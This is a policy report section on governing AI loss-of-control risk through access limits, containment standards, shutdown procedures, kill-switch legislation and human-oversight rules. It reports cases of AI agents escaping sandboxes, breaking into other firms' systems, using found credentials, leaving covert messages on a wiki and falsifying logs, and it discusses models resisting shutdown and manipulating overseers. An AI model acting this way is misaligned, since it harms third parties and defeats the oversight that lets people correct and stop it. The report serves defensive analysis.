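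Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so the largest developers also define thresholds by ability in their safety policies. SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a policy but lets them choose the thresholds. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, these policies also served as a foundation for New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

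OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, sets "critical" levels for severe risks and lower "tracked" levels for significant ones. The level closest to loss of control is a tracked level. A model reaches it if its situational awareness and ability to evade basic oversight are strong enough that, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google then periodically reviews the risk, including from high-risk internal uses. It considers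 the risk acceptable if a model reaches none of the framework's levels.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of 8 July, lists four "capability or usage" thresholds, one of which depends on how AI systems are used and what they can access as well as on their abilities. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act autonomously and deceive. Two of the other thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and the last concerns automated research. Anthropic would consider the last one met if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

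Thresholds are worth having when they make a company act on suspicion, as they can. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*.

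### The case against relying on thresholds

A model's abilities are hard to measure. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the research threshold then in force, but conceded that ruling this out had become harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Google also expects its assessments to involve some subjective analysis. A model that passes a test has the ability being tested, but one that fails may only have lacked the right instructions or tools. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. Models can also often recognise a test, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* treats this as a reason to rely less on test results in policy.

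For loss of control, it is not even clear what to measure. Stix and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about which abilities a system would need, what those abilities consist of, and how much of each would be dangerous. For example, some think a system would have to be able to copy itself to other machines, and others do not. Companies also set different thresholds for similar abilities. A model that could do the work of every AI researcher at four times the cost of employing them would cross Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's nearest equivalent, which requires "approximately comparable" costs.

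Abilities can also combine in ways that separate thresholds miss. For instance, a test of one OpenAI agent alone might have revealed little about what hundreds of them could do together in July.

Thresholds also become outdated. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, because its models are approaching or reaching the critical levels it imagined then. The problem with compute thresholds is different: smaller models catch up. Anthropic illustrates this by supposing that better methods make training three times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in just over two years. A regulator would have to either keep lowering the threshold, which would cover more and more models, or leave equally capable models unregulated. Training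 compute also excludes the computation a model does while it is working, yet the agents that kept probing OpenAI's network had large reasoning budgets.

The gap between the EU's threshold and California's matters because nobody has shown that loss of control becomes possible at either one. A country also cannot protect itself just by enforcing a low threshold at home, because an agent being tested abroad can still break into that country's computers.

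The July breach also happened during development, a stage that OpenAI's thresholds covered poorly. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, High. The research prototype that carried out most of the intrusion may have deserved a higher rating. A rule limiting what an agent can reach while it practises attacks would have applied to both models without anyone having to rate them.

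A threshold also works only if someone acts when a model crosses it. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not unconditionally promise to follow those recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Google may count a release as less risky if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already available. Both positions make some sense for one company in a competitive market, but a threshold that each developer chooses, measures and enforces for itself gives other countries little assurance.

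### Apollo's alternative: context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research propose that policymakers start with the conditions in which a model is used. Their framework has three steps: review the deployment context, then each affordance, then each permission. They see it as a complement to work on capabilities, and its main advantage is that companies and governments can use it now. Their example is an email assistant, but the same steps apply to systems in which other countries have more at stake.

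Suppose a grid company in Austria also supplies part of Slovenia and wants an AI agent to schedule maintenance on its power lines. The agent would decide when each line goes out of service and which crew does the work.

#### The deployment context

A deployment context combines an environment with a use. Stix and colleagues compare an AI system that transcribes old documents for an army with one that helps the same army choose targets. Both are in a military environment, but only the targeting system is in a *high-stakes* context. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and one failure is likely to set off others because the surroundings are too complex or leave too little time to respond. Stix and colleagues suggest critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as starting points.

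A bad maintenance schedule could cause a blackout. Suppose three lines supply the Slovenian region and each can carry 400 megawatts. If the agent takes one line out of service while demand is 700 megawatts, the other two can carry the load. But if one of those then fails, the last would have to carry all 700 megawatts and would shut down automatically to prevent damage. Maintenance should therefore wait until demand is below 400 megawatts. The company should treat the context as high-stakes, even though the agent doesn't operate any switches.

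The company must next work out how failures might spread, assuming that the agent will at some point malfunction or pursue the wrong aim. This analysis should include hospitals, water pumps and mobile phone masts in both countries. The company must then decide whether to use the agent at all. Stix and colleagues would reject some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. Scheduling maintenance is not one of them, provided that the company can limit the damage from a bad schedule.

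Stix and colleagues let the deployer decide which risks are acceptable. This is a problem for cross-border harm because the Austrian company may care less about a blackout in Slovenia than the Slovenians do. A standard based on their framework should give the Slovenian grid authority a say in the review, or at least require the company to give equal weight to harm in both countries.

#### Affordances and permissions

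The company now reviews everything it might give the agent under *least privilege*, the security principle that a user or program should have only the access its task needs. For each affordance, the company asks whether the agent could do the job without it, what else the agent could do with it, and whether permissions could limit it. For each permission, the company also weighs the benefit against the loss of human oversight.

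| What the agent might have | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment records and sensor readings | Granted as a read-only copy | The agent needs the data but has no reason to change it |
| Weather and demand forecasts | Granted as files from another program | The agent can use them without fetching them itself |
| Open internet access | Refused | Staff can supply anything else it needs |
| Crew calendars | Granted, showing only who is free | The reasons for an absence are private |
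| The maintenance schedule | May propose changes, which an engineer in each country approves | A mistake could cut off customers in either country |
| Switches that disconnect lines | Refused | Control-room staff already operate them |
| Deletion of old records | Refused, but it may archive them | Nobody may be able to recover a deleted record |
| New cloud accounts | Refused | The agent could give itself more computing power or wider access |

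The decision on the schedule is the hardest, because the agent is useless if it cannot affect the schedule. Approval by two engineers helps only if they have the time and information to spot a mistake. The company could add a program with no AI in it that rejects any schedule under which the failure of one more line would overload the rest. The program would apply the 400-megawatt rule however persuasive the agent's explanation was.

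Least privilege also limits what an intruder can do. Someone who hijacked the scheduling agent could read its files and propose bad schedules, but could not use it to disconnect a line. The overpowered shared account at Hugging Face is an example of what happens without least privilege.

The company must also decide whether the agent may ask for more access. During a storm, the agent might tell a tired technician that it could restore power sooner if it controlled the switches, and it might be right. But Stix and colleagues warn that a capable system could manipulate people who do not understand what they are granting, so the company should leave such decisions to a scheduled review rather than to whoever is on shift. It should also repeat the whole exercise at regular intervals and whenever the risk changes, for instance when a supplier replaces the model with a stronger one.

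#### How long the limits would last

Refusing an agent access makes it less useful. An agent that controls a power grid's switches might reroute power within seconds of a fault, and a company that denies its agent this control may fall behind one that allows it. Stix and colleagues expect such pressures to erode limits on access over time, and they think more advanced systems may find ways around the limits or persuade people to lift them.

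They also argue that once AI systems have enough ability and access to cause a loss of control, it will very probably happen eventually, because nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction. But that depends on how the yearly risk changes, not only on whether it is above zero. If the risk stayed at one in a thousand each year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 10% over a century and would keep rising towards certainty. If the risk started at that level but better safeguards halved it every year, the total chance would never exceed about 0.2%. Such rapid improvement seems optimistic while companies keep giving their agents more access.

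### Other triggers that avoid measuring ability

A standard could also tie duties to a single feature of a system or its use. Each of the obvious features to choose would cover some cases that the others miss.

*Intended use* is the easiest to check before anyone switches a system on. The EU AI Act already classifies many systems as high-risk on this basis, including safety components in the supply of electricity. But companies describe their own products, and the grid company could argue that a scheduling tool is not a safety component. Agents also stray from their intended use. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian statistics portal was supposed to be researching public spending on medicines, which would not have looked high-risk.

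*Access to critical infrastructure* would cover the scheduling agent whatever the company called it. Countries would first have to agree on what is critical. Stix and colleagues note that the EU's main cybersecurity directive includes space and public administration among its most critical sectors, whereas the American list includes dams and the defence industry. Countries would also have to agree on what counts as access. Any agent on the open internet can send requests to a foreign power company, so a rule that covered everything an agent might reach would cover almost every agent. A narrower rule for agents with an account or a direct connection would be workable, but it would not have covered the agent in Australia.

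*The ability to acquire computing power* matters because an agent that can rent servers may be able to keep running after its operator cuts it off. In this trigger, "ability" should mean something the agent has been given, such as a cloud account, a payment card or an administrator's password. If it means that the model is clever enough to obtain these things, the standard again depends on measuring capability. The narrower definition would miss cases like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents took over another company's cloud application that nobody had given them.

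*Irreversibility* applies to single actions, so an agent could work freely on most tasks and stop for approval before the few actions that nobody can undo. The approval has to come from software outside the model. Stix and colleagues mention that OpenAI trained its agent Operator to ask before irreversible actions such as purchases, but Operator still bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Irreversible actions can also be hard to identify. Control-room staff can reconnect a power line in minutes, but that may be too late for someone on a home ventilator. According to Anthropic's policy, irreversible sabotage would generally be sabotage that nobody notices, so whether people can undo an action depends partly on how well they monitor the agent.

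Access and irreversibility look like the best pair of criteria for addressing loss of control. A system's access determines whether it needs a full review, and its irreversible actions need a person's approval. Intended use is a helpful first filter, but it is too easy to evade by rewording the description. The list of sensitive kinds of access could include cloud accounts and payment cards.

Requirements about access also have an advantage across borders, because a Slovenian inspector could check a list of an agent's permissions without seeing the model's weights or agreeing with Austria about how capable the model is. The list might be wrong, just as OpenAI was wrong about its sandbox, so somebody also has to test whether the limits work.

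### The burden on small and harmless systems

Without thresholds, a rule meant for agents that run power grids could also apply to a school's timetable assistant, and compliance can be expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. That may be reasonable for an agent that practises cyberattacks, but it would be wasteful for a timetable assistant. Anthropic likewise wants regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary compliance work.

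Operators would have much less to do if their duties depended on what their systems can access. A spam filter that can only move messages into a folder has one possible action and one permission to review, which might take an afternoon. A standard could ask every operator to write a short list of what its system can reach, remove any unnecessary access, and name someone who can switch the system off. It could ask for threat models, outside tests and constant monitoring only once a system gains access to something like a power grid. This is still a threshold, but an operator can usually establish what it has connected an agent to more easily than the most the agent could do.

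Exempting small companies would be a mistake, because a firm with ten employees could build the grid agent on another company's model. Such a firm avoids the heaviest duties under SB 53's revenue test. That exemption suits a law about training frontier models but would make little sense in one about running power grids.

Capability thresholds are still better for some kinds of misuse. A model can help someone make a biological weapon through text alone, without access to a bank account, a server or anything else. Anthropic accordingly defines its two weapons thresholds by what a model can help people do, but includes access in its threshold for misaligned systems. Restricting an agent's permissions works best when the danger comes from what the system itself does, as it usually does in a loss of control.

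### How capability comes back in

The more serious objection is that a barrier adequate for one model may fail against a stronger one. OpenAI's agents soon got past the package server that the company had rebuilt in July, but a weaker model would probably have stayed inside the sandbox.

Apollo's framework also depends partly on capability. Reviewers use its checklist to consider what behaviour an affordance would unlock "given the AI system capabilities", and whether the system could manipulate people into granting it more access. The advice to repeat the review when a stronger model arrives also assumes that capability matters. Stix and colleagues claim only to be "largely sidestepping" the uncertainty about capabilities, which seems fair.

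OpenAI's rules since the breach are a similar mixture. Its strictest security applies to Astra, because of Astra's ability, and to all other cyber-related work regardless of the model. It requires monitoring of training and tests that involve tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This would tie the duty to an activity, although "frontier" is itself a judgement about capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges the company's safeguards by stage, from research to internal use to public release.

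A standard can impose the same duty on models at every level of capability, but almost certainly no single level of protection would suit them all. Building codes work in much the same way. Every bridge must carry its traffic safely, but a footbridge does not need supports as thick as those of a motorway bridge.

A standard could require any company that uses an AI agent to help run a power grid to show that the agent, with its current model, cannot disconnect a line without a person's approval. This requirement would apply however capable the model is, but the evidence needed to meet it would differ. A locked account and a few tests might be enough for a weak model. If the model is strong, the company might have to remove every connection between the agent and the switches, and check that the agent could not reach them through another machine or mislead the engineers who approve its schedules.

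This brings back some of the measurement problem, since the company must judge what its model could do to the barrier, but that question is narrower than whether the model could cause a catastrophe somewhere in the world. Some decisions also need much less measurement than others. For example, if the agent has no route to the switches, its skill at breaking into them matters far less than if a password were the only obstacle.

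The duty also requires a company that cannot show that its protection works to remove the model's access or use a different model. The grid company, for example, might have to go back to scheduling maintenance by hand, which would be slower but which it already knows how to do. Under a threshold rule, doubt about a model's ability can instead leave the model unregulated.

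## Containment and shutdown

Containment requirements specify what an AI system must be unable to reach, and shutdown requirements specify how people must be able to stop it if containment fails.

### What a containment requirement specifies

A standard for laboratories where AI agents practise cyberattacks would need at least four parts.

The first is *separation of networks*. The test machines should have no route to the internet, to the developer's other systems or to other agents' tests. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents shared a package server that had such a route. A developer could instead copy the necessary software onto the isolated network before the test begins.

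The next measure is *limits on outgoing connections and credentials*. If a test needs an outside connection, the usual rule is to block everything except a short list of approved destinations. Every service on that list becomes part of the barrier, including supporting services that engineers tend to forget. The environment should also contain no passwords or keys that work anywhere else, but this doesn't deal with credentials that an agent finds for itself. OpenAI describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another laboratory's agent had left exposed. Nobody had told the agents exactly how they could use the internet, which the institute considered a possible contributing cause. Written limits are therefore also worth having, though they don't replace technical ones.

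In *independent testing*, people who did not build the barrier try to get through it, preferably with agents as strong as those it has to hold. They should repeat the test for each new model, because earlier models' failure to escape is weak evidence that the barrier is sound. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays a case in which an OpenAI model searched for an hour until it found a flaw in its sandbox, whereas earlier models had given up.

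The standard should require a *safe state on failure*. If the barrier or the monitoring breaks down, all connections should close and the run should freeze until a person restarts it.

Several barriers are better than one, but only if they don't share a weakness. OpenAI drew this lesson from the July breach and now wants its measures for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack to be independent. Suppose two barriers each fail in one test in 100. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail in one test in 10,000. But if both rely on the same settings file, and an error in that file disables them both in one test in 500, they fail together about twenty times as often. An inspector who counted the barriers without checking what they share would miss nearly all of the risk.

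### Nuclear plants and software sandboxes

Some nuclear plants that keep their critical control systems off the internet use a device that lets data flow out to the office network but physically cannot carry anything back. An inspector can check much of this by following the cables, and even a skilled attacker cannot send data in through this link because it has no return path.

A software sandbox usually shares its hardware and parts of its network with other programs, and only code separates them. Sharing keeps costs low, and a developer can create thousands of sandboxes in minutes and delete them afterwards. But if that code has an undiscovered flaw, so does every sandbox built on it.

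Physical isolation isn't perfect either. The malicious software Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive. AI developers would also have to move far more data in and out of an isolated system than a power plant does, because they constantly change their models and software and need to get the results out. Isolating all AI development would probably be impractical, but isolating the tests in which agents practise attacks seems reasonable, since these tests are a small share of the work and the most likely to end in a break-in.

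This kind of containment does not suit most products. An agent that books flights, for example, has to communicate with the airline. Operators of such products must instead rely on limiting the agent's permissions and being able to stop it.

Many nuclear reactors also default to a safe state if the power fails. Electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and when the magnets lose power, the rods drop and stop the chain reaction without a human decision. But stopping the reaction is not always enough. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the fuel kept producing heat, the tsunami disabled the cooling, and three cores melted. Similarly, an AI agent can leave programs running after it has stopped.

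### ISO/IEC TS 8200: states and handovers

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), usually called TS 8200, is a technical specification that sets out a framework for designing AI systems so that someone can intervene in them. A system is controllable if it can show its state to a controller and can accept and carry out the controller's instructions. The controller can be an authorised person or something else outside the AI system, such as a monitoring program.

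A *safe state* neither involves nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. All other states are unsafe, including uncertain ones. In an *out of control state*, the system cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions, for instance because communications have failed. Designers should choose states that last long enough to test, that qualified people can observe through logs or similar means, and that operators can bring about through defined steps.

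By these definitions, OpenAI's agents were in an unsafe state in July but probably not out of control, because the stop commands worked once staff sent them. The first condition was not met, because staff did not know what the agents were doing.

Much of TS 8200 is about *transfer of control*, in which one controller releases the system's control points, such as a switch, and another takes them over. The transfer alone does not change what the system does. Suppose an engineer takes over from the Austrian grid company's scheduling agent during a storm. For a few minutes the engineer may not know which repairs the agent has already arranged, and the agent may still be proposing changes. Designers are supposed to reduce this uncertainty on both sides, and the handover can include a confirmation that the new controller is in charge.

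The *cost of control* includes time, energy, materials and side effects outside the system. For example, if the engineer freezes the schedule, some repairs will be late. Counting these costs beforehand matters because operators who discover them in an emergency may hesitate to act.

TS 8200 also covers verification (whether the controls work as specified) and validation (whether they meet the actual need). It separates functional tests from non-functional ones. For a stop button, a functional test might check that the agent stops, while a non-functional test might measure how long that takes.

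The framework fits a machine with a few recognisable states better than an agent built on a language model. "Running" could describe both an agent scheduling repairs and one looking for a way out of its sandbox. The first condition is also of little use if the agent falsifies the records people use to determine its state. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had done this on a small scale.

### IEEE 7009: failing safely

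IEEE 7009 covers what a system should do when something goes wrong. IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), the document that authorised the project, called for procedures to measure, test and certify how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong, and for instructions on improving a system that performs poorly. It also called for clear technical criteria for safely ending "unsuccessful or compromised operations". The drafters expected to finish in 2019, but IEEE did not publish the standard until July 2024 (IEEE, 2024). In *A Brief Introduction To The Evidence Base*, Wallace, who chairs the working group, describes the standard as a requirement-based framework.

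IEEE P7009 was drafted mostly with ordinary breakdowns in mind. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2022) lists environmental stresses, the system's inadequate model of its environment, and worn-out components. Landing is a sensible safe state for a drone that loses its signal, but it is less obvious what an agent should do if it fails halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new server. Stopping at once might leave some records in neither place.

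Neither ISO/IEC TS 8200 nor IEEE 7009 seems to have been written for a system that searches for ways around its limits, or for one that runs as hundreds of copies on several companies' machines. They also can't give one stopping time for all systems, because a drone and a chatbot need different ones. A regulator could still take its terms from TS 8200 and its approach to testing from IEEE 7009, and set the time limits itself. Price may affect who uses them, because TS 8200 costs 159 Swiss francs and IEEE 7009 is free.

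A planned companion standard, IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, addresses the problem more directly. It is meant to help people intervene when a system behaves anomalously. IEEE authorised the project in November 2024, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still listed it as forthcoming in June 2026.

### Shutdown as a sequence

Shutting down an AI agent takes five steps, although the term "kill switch" suggests a single action. A person or an automated system must *detect* that the agent is misbehaving, *identify* which agent it is and who runs it, *decide* to stop it, *carry out* the decision, and *confirm* that no copy is still running.

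Suppose an agent starts breaking into other companies' computers at two in the morning, one every ten minutes. The on-call engineer is not allowed to stop it and has to wait four hours for a manager. The table compares this with two possible improvements.

| Step | Minutes at present | With instant detection | If the engineer may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Identification | 30 | 30 | 30 |
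| Decision | 240 | 240 | 10 |
| Execution | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *Time until the agent stops* | *290* | *275* | *60* |
| Confirmation | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| *Total* | *350* | *335* | *120* |
| Machines broken into | 29 | 27 | 6 |

Changing who may give the shutdown order would save 23 machines, compared with two for a perfect alarm. A standard that only required the stop button to work within five minutes would change nothing here, because the button already does. A better standard would set a time limit for the whole shutdown sequence and require the company to record how long each step takes in a drill.

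The step that delays the response varies between incidents. In July, OpenAI took a week after the intrusion had ended to identify its own agents as the intruders. On 27 June, the staff had detected and identified the problem but decided to let the run continue, which a stop button cannot prevent.

It is easy to neglect checking that a shutdown has worked. Scientific American quotes Hugging Face's description of the July attack as coming from "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", so stopping one of them would have been little evidence that the attack was over. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can halt every agent that depends on it by halting the model, wherever the rest of the agent's software is. However, programs that the agents have already started elsewhere may keep running, and so may any copy of the model outside those servers.

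Agents can also leave messages for later agents to find. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents used a German programming wiki as a message board for about two months and made more than 15,000 edits. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page. Confirmation of a shutdown should therefore cover leftover messages, files and stolen credentials as well as running copies. Some of these may be on foreign servers that the developer has no right to search.

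### The escape of September 2026

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model got around the restrictions on its training environment and consulted an outside chatbot to answer a research question. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026).

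The model was loose for up to 168 minutes, and almost 90% of that time came after a person had seen the alert. OpenAI had greatly improved its detection since July, but this delay cancelled most of the benefit. Staff may have been slow to act because they assumed the automatic stop had worked. If so, a rule that someone must confirm every stop within five minutes would have caught the failure.

OpenAI considered the episode less severe than its earlier incidents, which seems right given what the model did. It is more worrying as a test of the company's safeguards. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since it announced better sandboxes and monitoring on 18 August. It may not have been the only one, since the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI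 agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions about that evidence.

OpenAI responded by suspending training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. It also added blocks at two independent layers and decided to retrain the model concerned from scratch. It had already paused training for two weeks after the July breach. This time it required itself to validate that it had closed the gap and to carry out more red-teaming before restarting. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI chose them and would judge for itself whether it had met them. A standard could require an outside tester to make that judgment.

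### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the US government order shutdowns. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July, according to Lieu's office (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the breach probably drew attention to the bill rather than prompting it.

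The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems. These companies would have to be able to stop running a system, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. They would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it. The Department of Homeland Security would publish voluntary standards for shutdown within 180 days. It could also require graduated measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to a backup.

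If the department determined that a serious incident had occurred, it could order any of these stops. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then verify this through an audit, an inspection or similar means. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Penalties for disobeying could reach $20 million a day.

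The bill addresses execution and confirmation well, the steps that failed or may have failed in September, but it does less for the earlier steps. The department can give an order only after an incident has occurred, and 15 days is longer than the whole attack on Hugging Face.

The bill's definition of an incident is a bigger problem. It covers, among other things, interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitoring, and the pursuit of unintended goals, but only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test in July. A government lawyer could argue that they left the test when they entered another company's network. That argument seems right, but the bill should settle the matter by excluding only tests that stay inside their barrier. An unreleased prototype might also fall outside the bill, because the bill covers technology that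 companies make available to others.

A capable system might also resist shutdown. Semafor reports that models can copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable the switch, and that they have already been caught trying all three. The bill would let the government punish a company whose switch fails, which gives the company a reason to build a better one but would not stop a system whose switch has failed.

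### The export-control order of June 2026

The US government has already taken two AI models out of service worldwide without a kill-switch law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence for any export or transfer of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including to its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the effect "a global kill switch". Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

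The government issued the order over concerns about misuse. It believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help with cyberattacks. Anthropic said the method was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, 18 days after it began (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, 2026).

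The legal basis was uncertain. Officials had often used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The government did not publish the letter. Rozenshtein thinks export law clearly applies to a model's weights. But a customer who queries a model never receives the weights, and it is far from clear that answering the queries counts as an export. He wants Congress to create a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process. Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reported criticism from both supporters and opponents of AI regulation.

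The episode shows that a cooperative company can withdraw a closed-weight model everywhere within hours. It is poor evidence about loss of control, because neither model resisted. Export controls would also be the wrong tool for a breach like July's. They restrict who may receive or use a model, so American employees could have kept running a dangerous test inside the company.

### Copies that a national order cannot reach

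What a government can do about a system depends mainly on where the copies run.

| Where a copy runs | What the developer's government can do | Whose help it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | Order the developer to stop it for users everywhere | The developer's |
| A domestic cloud company's data centre abroad | Probably stop it through the company | The cloud company's, and the host state's if its laws conflict |
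| A foreign company's servers, after a theft or an escape | Ask for it to be stopped | The foreign company's or its government's |
| Private machines, after the developer published the weights | Stop further downloads from sites it can regulate | Every owner's |

The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials investigate outside the United States where the law allows, but if a server were in Singapore, Singapore's government would have to order its shutdown. The no-harm rule may require the government to do so once somebody has warned it, and it would need legal powers over cloud companies to give that order.

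Developers cannot recall model weights once they are published, so any safeguard that depends on the developer must come before publication. The bill would mostly not cover published weights, since it applies to companies that offer a system through a hosted service or something similar. After publication, a government can still require each operator on its territory to be able to stop its own copy. That would help with accidents at law-abiding companies but not with a copy whose operator ignores the law.

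Open weights also have a safety benefit, because no foreign company or government could have switched off the model that Hugging Face used to analyse the July attack.

### What a shutdown does to foreign users

A shutdown can itself cause cross-border harm. If a Brazilian hospital used a closed American model to sort urgent cases, an order like the one in June would cut off its access without warning, although neither the hospital nor Brazil had done anything wrong. The order may still be right if the model is out of control, because the model could harm the hospital too. It is much harder to defend if the danger comes from a few customers whose accounts the company could have suspended.

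The AI Kill Switch Act would provide some protection against this. Officials would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and the duty to notify users is not limited to Americans. The bill should say whether foreign infrastructure counts as critical infrastructure, which it currently does not. A standard could also require operators of essential services to keep a backup that does not depend on the same model, and to practise switching to it.

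Governments that issue shutdown orders have their own reason to use them sparingly. If foreign customers expect Washington to cut them off over disputes that have little to do with safety, they will be more likely to choose open-weight models or build their own. Later orders would then cover fewer of the systems that might need stopping.

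## Human oversight and monitoring

A stop button helps only if someone notices in time that an AI agent needs stopping. European law will require human supervision of some AI systems, and standards bodies are drafting the details. Experiments with people in similar roles suggest that this supervision will often fail unless companies test it.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include safety components in the electricity supply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed its application from August 2026 to December 2027 for such systems, and later for some others. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text from July 2026, the provider (roughly, the company that makes the system) must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The provider can build oversight measures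 into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it (the "deployer"), or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

The provider must also enable the human supervisors, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
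- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

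Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no time limit, maximum workload or acceptable error rate. An inspector could use it to check that a system has a stop button, but not whether the person overseeing the system would press it soon enough. Even if Article 14 had applied in July 2026, it would probably not have covered OpenAI's agents, because OpenAI was testing them internally and they were not a high-risk product on the European market.

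### The draft standards

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards committees, are working on more precise requirements. An earlier draft, listed by Serbia's standards institute (ISS, 2025), combined logging, transparency and human oversight. The committees have since split it into three documents. prEN 18229-1 now covers only logging, and human oversight has moved to prEN 18229-3.

The oversight draft is much closer to something an inspector could check. Its clauses appear in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN. The draft begins with risk scenarios and a "reaction timeframe", and sorts oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Other clauses cover overloaded supervisors and cases where nobody can intervene in real time. The draft also includes testing for automation bias, whereas Article 14 mentions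 only awareness of it.

A log is a dated record of events. Under CEN-CENELEC's draft logging standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), companies would determine which events to record and keep reassessing that list. The events include those that help people analyse hazardous situations, notice substantial changes to a system, or monitor it in use. The draft refers to another unfinished standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes as setting common requirements and an information model for logs. Such a standard could help investigators combine records from companies in different countries.

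ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), would apply to any organisation and to a system's whole life cycle. It says it extends TS 8200, the specification on controllability. The standard uses "human oversight" for both control and monitoring, which Manheim and Homewood want to keep separate. Because it is guidance, an auditor would presumably find it hard to fail a company for ignoring it.

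The table gives the latest recorded stage of each draft, according to CEN-CENELEC, DIN and CEN-CENELEC's separate entry for the transparency part.

| Document | Subject | Stage |
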